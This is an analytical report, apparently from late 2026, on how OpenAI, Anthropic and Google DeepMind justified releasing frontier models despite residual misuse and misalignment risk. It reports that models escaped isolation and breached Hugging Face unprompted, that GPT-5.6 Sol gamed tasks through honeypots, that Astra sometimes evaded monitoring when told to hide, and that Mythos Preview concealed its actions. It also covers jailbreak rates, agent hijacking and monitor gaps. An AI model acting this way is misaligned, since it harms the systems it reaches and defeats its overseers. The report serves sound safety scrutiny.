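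OpenAI also came to describe its safeguards more modestly. In 2025, it claimed that with safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" through the routes it had mapped. For Astra, it wrote that refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction", and that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. The newer description is more believable, but it makes the missing explanation more important, because friction stops only some attackers and someone has to decide how much is enough.

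That depends on how much Astra would help an attacker who got past the safeguards. Astra scored 56% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 42% for GPT-5 and the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. On a test built from unpublished laboratory protocols, Astra scored 48% and GPT-5 scored 33%. SecureBio also tested how well a version of Astra with its refusals removed could plan to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. This version produced the first answer to receive full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable in practice.

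Test scores overstated how much the 2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, and they may do the same for Astra. OpenAI cited earlier laboratory studies but gave no results from a trial of Astra. It said further studies might change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

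## How did OpenAI justify releasing a model at its Critical level?

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. The company released it on 3 September 2026, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out that rating. OpenAI argued that it had sufficiently minimized the risk by training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitoring its users and the model, and reserving its most advanced cyber abilities for vetted people. It published a good deal of evidence for this. But OpenAI did not update its framework before the release, though it had expected to, and it kept working on Astra during weeks when a strict reading of the framework required a halt.

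### The rule for Critical models

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI worried that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

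For High models, OpenAI described the safeguards it might use and how it could test them. It had no such list for Critical models, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also required extra safeguards while developing any model that had reached Critical or that it forecast would do so, whether or not it planned a release.

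The halt makes sense as a stopgap because in 2025 OpenAI didn't know what safeguards a Critical model would need. It said it would stop and work them out when a model reached that level.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the breach. Astra was not involved, but the breach showed that a model could do real damage before its developer had decided whether to release it.

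OpenAI responded by cutting off research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then restoring them one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which interrupted some of Astra's training.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

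On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other jobs, and promised to revise its framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days later.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

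| What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What it had done by 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard | Paused some training and any Astra work that fell short of new security controls, but continued other Astra work |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Promised an update without publishing one |
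| It would require safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk during development | Tightened isolation, monitored Astra's use of tools, and required an alignment evaluation before internal use |
| Leadership would make the final decision, informed by the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, informed by the group's review |

OpenAI did not update its Preparedness Framework when it had expected to, and it does not appear to have published a new version since. On 28 September OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, outlines its safeguards from training to deployment. Because an expectation is weaker than a promise,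 the missing update alone doesn't prove a breach.

Whether OpenAI broke the commitment to halt depends partly on what counts as specifying a standard. In August the company set detailed security requirements, such as designing its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself give access to the internet. On 1 September it added the two aims described in section 2, robustly preventing malicious use and rapidly containing harmful actions by the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that OpenAI had "requirements and expectations for safe development" that varied with the level of risk. OpenAI may therefore have a full Critical standard internally, and it never specifically promised to publish one. It has not published a level of performance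 that the safeguards had to reach.

The other difficulty is when the commitment took effect. OpenAI could argue that it applied only once the company had determined that Astra was Critical. OpenAI announced that determination on 1 September, and by then it had specified its safeguards, so on this reading it never had to halt development. The reading fits the wording, but it would mean the commitment barely constrains a company. A company could keep developing a model under the label "cannot rule out Critical" for as long as it needed, then announce the rating and the safeguards on the same day.

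It also fits badly with OpenAI's behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. From August 2026 it applied its strictest security controls to Astra on the grounds that the model might be Critical. If a possible Critical rating was enough to require those controls, it was arguably enough to require the halt too. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra on 7 August until the standard was ready, but it stopped only part of it.

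The partial pause may still have been sensible. Some of the continuing work was testing and safety research, and a complete halt would have prevented OpenAI from learning how Astra behaved. The company could have written an exception for such work into the framework. It redesigned much of its research network in those weeks, so it should also have been able to publish a short interim standard.

The precedent matters because OpenAI has the same rule for Critical models in biology and in AI self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company launched two more models with Critical cyber ratings on 17 November and rated one of them High for self-improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell whether the company would stop development or continue under improvised controls if a later model might be able to automate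 AI research completely.

### How dangerous is Astra without safeguards?

OpenAI based the Critical rating on automated tests and on experts' attempts to see what Astra could do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text to do it. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days.

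Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra produced a chain of exploits that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are about inherent risk. OpenAI notes that its benchmark scores reflect the less restricted access it gives vetted security workers, not the standard version of Astra. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, whose safeguards protected against a danger that might not have existed. Whether Astra's remaining risk is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on its safeguards.

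### What does a 91.5% refusal rate show?

OpenAI's headline figure for misuse was the 91.5% refusal rate from section 2, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives uncertainty ranges of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. These ranges are far apart, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The cyber prompts were deliberately difficult. Like the biology prompts in section 5, they come from a group of tests that OpenAI selected because they had worked on earlier models, so the true failure rate for ordinary malicious requests is probably well below 8.5%. Still, it is uncomfortable that the lowest of Astra's five scores in these tests was for cybersecurity, the field where OpenAI considers it most dangerous. The other four scores, for biology and violence, were between 94.7% and 98.3%, though the prompts may not have been equally hard.

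Repeated attempts weaken this protection, as in section 1's example. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need eight for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with two for Sol. The training helped, but if it were the only safeguard, it would delay a persistent attacker by only a few minutes.

The same rate is compatible with very different levels of residual risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 attackers each want one working exploit:

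- If each tries once, 85 get past the refusals. If a separate monitor blocks 90% of those, eight or nine succeed.
- If somebody shares a jailbreak that defeats both the refusals and the monitor, nearly all 1,000 could succeed.
- If each attack needs five separate prohibited answers and each attacker has one independent try at each, the chance of getting all five is about one in 225,000. Probably none of them succeeds.

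None of this includes the harm a successful attack would cause, which could range from one stolen password to a national power failure. OpenAI assessed three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It has not published estimates of how likely these scenarios are with Astra available.

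OpenAI's case for its biology safeguards relied on attackers needing help for weeks or months. A cyberattack can be much faster, and attackers can copy a working exploit for free. OpenAI recognises that they may also split the work into harmless-looking steps across several conversations or accounts. It therefore says it assesses risk across a whole operation, which a refusal rate for individual requests can't measure.

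### The other protections against misuse

As with biology, OpenAI supplements Astra's refusals with classifiers that check requests and answers, and it can restrict or ban accounts. If it considers a user risky, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both offensive and defensive uses. OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitor, the model that judges whether flagged content is dangerous, performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, although the abilities the monitor is meant to contain had grown a great deal. Most of the reported improvement was therefore in Astra's own refusals.

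In red-teaming, previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against these and says it is still testing the protections. The four private red-teaming organisations mentioned in section 5 found no qualifying jailbreak.

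Restricted access probably matters more. OpenAI gives vetted security workers a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue, starting with a small group of testers. On a test of writing exploits that prove a flaw is real, Astra completed 92% of tasks with this access and 2.4% without it. On broader simulated attacks, it completed 76.9% and 7.4%. The tests did not include jailbreaks, but they show that ordinary customers get very little of the ability that made Astra Critical unless they can defeat its safeguards.

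Vetted users also pose a risk, because an attacker could steal one of their accounts or a user could go beyond the work OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and continues to monitor them. The residual risk from this group depends mainly on how well OpenAI checks identities and purposes, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Would Astra attack on its own?

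No malicious user was behind the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI also needed evidence about what Astra would do without being told to. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its models had been running when they broke into Hugging Face, and added "honeypots". These are fake targets that let a model cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems when it can't solve the task it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

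The tasks were hard enough to test whether a model would cheat. In a slightly revised version that OpenAI published on 22 September, Sol tried to use the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and solved the task honestly in only 0.3%. OpenAI ran both versions without the cyber safeguards that normally apply to customers' requests, so the original result is evidence about Astra's own behaviour.

Astra could still make attempts in use even though it made none in testing. If OpenAI had run 300 tests and seen no attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which could mean many attempts across the enormous number of tasks Astra carries out. OpenAI also designed the test after the breach and trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting security restrictions. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits in general, or only in situations like the one people were worried about.

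OpenAI simulated ordinary work by replaying more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is an improvement, but the flags Astra still received are a better guide to normal use than a score of zero on one test.

OpenAI's second layer of protection is a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and follows its actions whenever it uses tools for customers. The monitor can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user wanted. It doesn't approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. Some requests through OpenAI's developer interface lack the information needed to link them into one conversation. The monitor can raise an alert about these requests but can't automatically pause them.

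The company uses a similar system internally, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent that can break into a company network could keep acting for up to an hour after it is detected.

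OpenAI admitted that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these findings come mainly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

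That reply is fair about the average risk. But the monitor is there for when alignment fails, and a misaligned model might also hide its behavior, so alignment and monitoring are less independent than they look. OpenAI listed the problem among the seven most important facts about the launch, but didn't explain how much worse monitorability would have to get before it would hold a model back.

### Does the Hugging Face breach count against the release?

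OpenAI said retrospective tests showed that the safeguards it applied to customers' use at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It also said Astra's safeguards were stronger. This is relevant to the public release but much less reassuring about development, because the breach happened in a test where OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. The company has to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, so it will keep running its most dangerous models with some protections off.

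Those tests depend on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI strengthened both after the breach and acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or every internal use involving tools. The evidence that it had sufficiently minimized the risk during development is mostly descriptions of new controls, with much less about how well they performed under attack.

### Objections to the timing

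The most obvious complaint is that OpenAI wrote the rules while it was deciding whether Astra met them. eWeek called the August measures emergency safeguards and argued that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made them permanent. OpenAI answered that model progress required an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It could also point out that the improvised rules were stricter than the ones for High models, and that it had accepted substantial delays to meet them. The stricter rules and the delays are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but a company with a finished model still has a strong incentive to set a standard the model can pass.

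Outsiders also had little time to object. OpenAI published a summary of its case on 1 September and released the details of its safeguard testing only in the system card, which came out with the model. It deserves credit for warning the public on 7 August, but nobody outside the company and its chosen testers could examine the full argument before the release.

OpenAI argues that it should move quickly because defenders need these abilities before attackers get them. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders the advantage. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of preparing for similar models from other developers. That concern is reasonable, since Axios reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations.

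This is a strong argument for Daybreak Blue, which gives defenders most of what they need, but a weaker one for selling Astra to everyone else, because the standard version refuses much of the advanced security work. The general release has to be justified by Astra's usefulness for other things, such as programming and research. OpenAI did not weigh those benefits against the cyber risk in its 1 September announcement or its safety overview. Its framework didn't require it to, because the Safety Advisory Group only had to decide whether the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

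## How have Anthropic and Google DeepMind judged their misuse safeguards?

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4. The model had done so well in tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The company therefore released it with stronger protections, called ASL-3 after the third of its AI Safety Levels, and, like OpenAI, described this as a precaution.

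### The jailbreaks Anthropic decided to tolerate

Anthropic aimed the new safeguards at universal jailbreaks. When it announced them, it said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Tricking Claude into giving one forbidden answer would therefore only show a flaw that Anthropic had already accepted.

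Like OpenAI with ChatGPT agent, Anthropic reasoned that a few stray answers aren't enough to build a weapon, and it was still relying on this argument in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also argued in that month's Risk Report that its models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone could get from a single conversation. He agrees that long use is probably more dangerous, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on one step that a single answer could solve.

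His objection matters most for attackers who already know a lot, because a trained team may need help in only one place, while a novice will probably get stuck in many. Anthropic designed ASL-3 around people with basic training, so tolerating narrow jailbreaks was reasonable in 2025. That tolerance is harder to defend for newer models that might also help well-resourced teams.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection: limits on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers as the model writes, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The classifiers had the best published evidence. When Anthropic tested an early version, they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts written by a model from 86% to 4.4%. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026), they also raised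 costs and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Persistent attackers would get through more often, but Anthropic had decided it could tolerate isolated successes.

Anthropic also asked people to look for universal jailbreaks. In the first trial, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to break a more usable version over about a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, at least one with a universal jailbreak. So when Anthropic released Opus 4 three months later, it knew that determined people could defeat this kind of safeguard. Its case for the safeguards depended on making universal jailbreaks rare and fixing them quickly.

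### Eleven months with the filters off

The most serious known failure of these safeguards was a gap in coverage, not a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology content did not run on any of this traffic.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports details that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access to models without these filters, and they had around 133 million exchanges with them. Vendors vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers that ASL-3 is meant to guard against. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging,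 so nobody received a warning.

Anthropic later had another Claude model search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

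This is fairly reassuring, but the fact that the conversations were short is weaker evidence than it seems. The contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a project over many conversations. If each conversation looked harmless, the search might have missed it.

The gap also undermined a rating in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had examined universal jailbreaks and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low", but it had not considered the vendors' platforms as a route to misuse. The classifiers were still off when it published the report. In August it corrected the February rating up to "low" and wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

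Mowshowitz thinks people going around Anthropic's classifiers is the right thing to worry about. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. The 4.4% figure does not apply to traffic that never reaches a classifier.

### What "low" meant in August 2026

Anthropic gives a risk level for both existing and novel chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyberattacks.

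| Misuse threat | February 2026 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low, but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks | No rating | No rating |

As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic does not strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium", but it did publish some probabilities for novel weapons. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor would try to develop one, and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeded, Anthropic estimated a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would use the weapon or release it by accident.

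Multiplying these gives between one chance in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade for a single actor. Anthropic's overall range is about ten times higher, from one in 20,000 to one in 50, which is what ten such actors would produce. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially for large countries that expect to succeed, and he would put the risk above one in 50 even without AI.

The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic wrote that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At that rate, a 0.2% chance of such an event would mean at least tens of billions a year, and Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The range covers the overall danger from novel weapons, though. To judge Claude's residual risk, a reader needs to know how much Claude adds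 to that danger, and they can't tell that from the word "low".

In May 2026, Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for this threat from models that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such work requires. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. In August, it wrote that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have crossed the old one.

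Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses this threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Because of the rewording, Anthropic did not have to say whether it could make that argument itself. But it treated biology on its newest public model much more strictly than its policy required.

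Anthropic's Risk Report has no chapter on cyberattacks because they are not one of the four threats in its policy. Mowshowitz sees the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk anyway. The omission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in September that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had its strongest overall cyber capabilities yet. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in the same field shortly before.

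Anthropic has taken practical steps against cyber misuse. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company's plan to keep customer data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can connect requests that look harmless individually. The company said it had caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. But Anthropic has not used this evidence to make a public judgement that the remaining cyber risk is acceptable.

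Anthropic's argument for going ahead is just as broad. The cost-benefit test in its August report, described in section 3, might justify the company's existence, but it does not show that releasing a particular model now is better than waiting three months for a stronger classifier.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of access

In 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It then released the same underlying model in two versions, which Nusca (2026) describes as Fable for wide release and Mythos for limited access. Anthropic did not offer the public this level of capability until Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

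The inherent risk of the two versions is the same, so the release decision depended on safeguards and access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This avoided the difficult task of telling good and bad requests apart, but many students and scientists lost the model's help with biology so that everyone could use it for other things.

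Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it did not meet the threshold for novel ones. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. That uncertainty makes a broad block easier to justify than a finely tuned one. Fable 5 was also one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July, which is some outside evidence that the safeguards are strong.

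For Mythos, the residual risk depends on who has access and how well Anthropic controls it. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to several of its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block biology content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model's weights, and Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons. But limiting access reduces risk only to the extent that Anthropic can detect unauthorised users, and it learned of this breach from an outside tip.

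Someone might also hijack an approved customer's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. Anthropic considered this a very unlikely route to biological weapons because hijacking agents for free computing is much easier and people already have a strong financial incentive to do it, yet nobody is known to have managed it on a significant scale. This is decent evidence that such attacks are hard, but it is weaker evidence about a government that wants help with one specific weapon and is willing to spend heavily on a single target.

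Theft is a bigger weakness in the arrangement. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so someone who stole either would have the full model without safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop the most capable state attackers, and says no other frontier developer can either. Yet in explaining why it had blocked biology, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Fable's filters may keep those states from using the public product, but would not stop them from using stolen weights.

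The split was still a better decision than releasing Mythos to everyone or withholding it completely. A general release would have relied on safeguards that Anthropic didn't yet trust, and withholding the model would have kept it from people repairing software. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Because these benefits come from a known group of users, they are much easier to weigh against the risk than the general benefits in the Risk Report.

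### Why did Anthropic pause general releases in November?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026) reported that the pause would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

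Anthropic does not appear to have published a test result or described an incident that prompted the pause. On the same day, it announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Amodei said this delay was meant to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety" and was not a response to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

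The August report contains two reasons for Anthropic to doubt its own measurements. Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing that some of its filters were off, and, according to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. These are plausible reasons for the release pause, but Anthropic already knew both when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause. It may have learned something in those weeks that it hasn't disclosed. It seems more likely that it expected its next models to be too capable for the current filters, or that it decided to hold the filters to a higher standard.

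Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. Since April 2026 the company has stated explicitly that it may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Ending the pause will also be at Anthropic's discretion, because it does not appear to have announced how good the filters must become. It could base a test on its existing goal of making its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic could measure that and commit to releasing nothing new to the public until it meets the goal.

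The pause is also narrower than some headlines suggested. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it continued to accept the residual risk of Fable 5.2 with the current filters. The pause applies to general release, so it seems Anthropic could still give a new model to approved organisations, as it did with Mythos.

Commercial motives are difficult to rule out in either direction. Anthropic's shares rose, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, even though investors might have been expected to dislike a pause only eleven days after the company joined the stock market. Nolan also notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. A pause that pleases both investors and critics harms the company less than it appears to, though it still reduces the risk from misuse while it lasts.

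### Google DeepMind's judgements on Gemini

In 2025, Google DeepMind instead relied mainly on evidence that its models were not yet dangerous enough to need a full case for their safeguards. It publishes its evaluation results and plans for safeguards in safety reports, and summarises them in its model cards.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer on hard problems, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reaching an alert threshold is a warning and does not by itself mean the model is too dangerous.

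In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a critical level, though it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in an older hacking test but could not complete any in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Its answers about weapons were accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not complete enough to significantly help attackers with low or moderate resources.

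Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its thresholds, so it had little need to explain which jailbreaks it would tolerate in Gemini 3 Pro or how often its filters could fail. Its published reasoning is mostly about what the model can't do. OpenAI made the same kind of argument for its open-weight models, but Google can still add safeguards to Gemini if the capability tests turn out to be wrong.

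Anthropic had to defend the protections it applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, so outsiders have had much more to examine and criticise than they have had with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's approach is reasonable if its tests are accurate and its thresholds are set correctly, but there is little published evidence about its safeguards for a reader who doubts either.

Google DeepMind should have more of this reasoning to publish now that its lower, tracked tier also calls for a residual risk assessment. For a published assessment to be as informative as Anthropic's account of ASL-3, Google DeepMind would have to state which attacks its safeguards are meant to stop and which it is prepared to let through.

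Anthropic has been unusually open about its failures. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But no outside reviewer had checked Anthropic's conclusions in that report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 under Anthropic's schedule.

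## How do developers accept the risk of misaligned models?

A developer can start estimating the risk of misuse by asking how many people want to do harm and how often they try. That doesn't work for misalignment, where the model itself is the source of harm. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy would sabotage its developer's research in some situation, the others probably would too. There may be no dangerous copies or a very large number of them.

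Withholding a model from the public also gives less protection against misalignment. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments before anyone outside can use them, and a misaligned model could do damage during that work. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5. The company still had to judge Model 2's risk because its own staff were using it.

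Good test results are also harder to interpret than they are for a classifier, because a model might behave better when it is being tested. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an aligned model always passes the tests. If a misaligned model would fail 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would fail only 20% of the time because it often recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance to only about 4%. The developer sees the same result in both cases and may not know which applies.

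### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a series of assessments of this risk, beginning with a pilot on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the pilot as practice for obligations the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pilot covered actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had already been selling Opus 4 for five months, so the pilot could not have informed the decision to release it. An internal team and METR reviewed the assessment, including the passages Anthropic removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025).

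Anthropic's policy at the time required a case about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to be confident that a model had not crossed the threshold, and said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

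| Date | Models | Anthropic's conclusion about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |
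| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's wording hardly changed for eight months, although its models improved a great deal. It described the risk as "very low" for both Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, even though it considered Mythos Preview riskier. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had also actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic judged that this behavior did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions.

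### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic's February report relied on an assessment of how the model behaved and on prior expectations, based on factors such as experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. In August the company made a more formal argument, in which the risk from each kind of misalignment is the product of three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It supported its estimates with eight claims. In some of these, it distinguished "pervasive" misalignment, which appears in a broad range of situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

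| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour seen so far mostly served the assigned task and did not look systematic |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, the training process, and an alignment assessment |
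| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience with Anthropic's models, with less confidence than for pervasive misalignment |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably have to try repeatedly, and staff would catch at least one attempt |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Limited, and partly dependent on models being bad at acting covertly |
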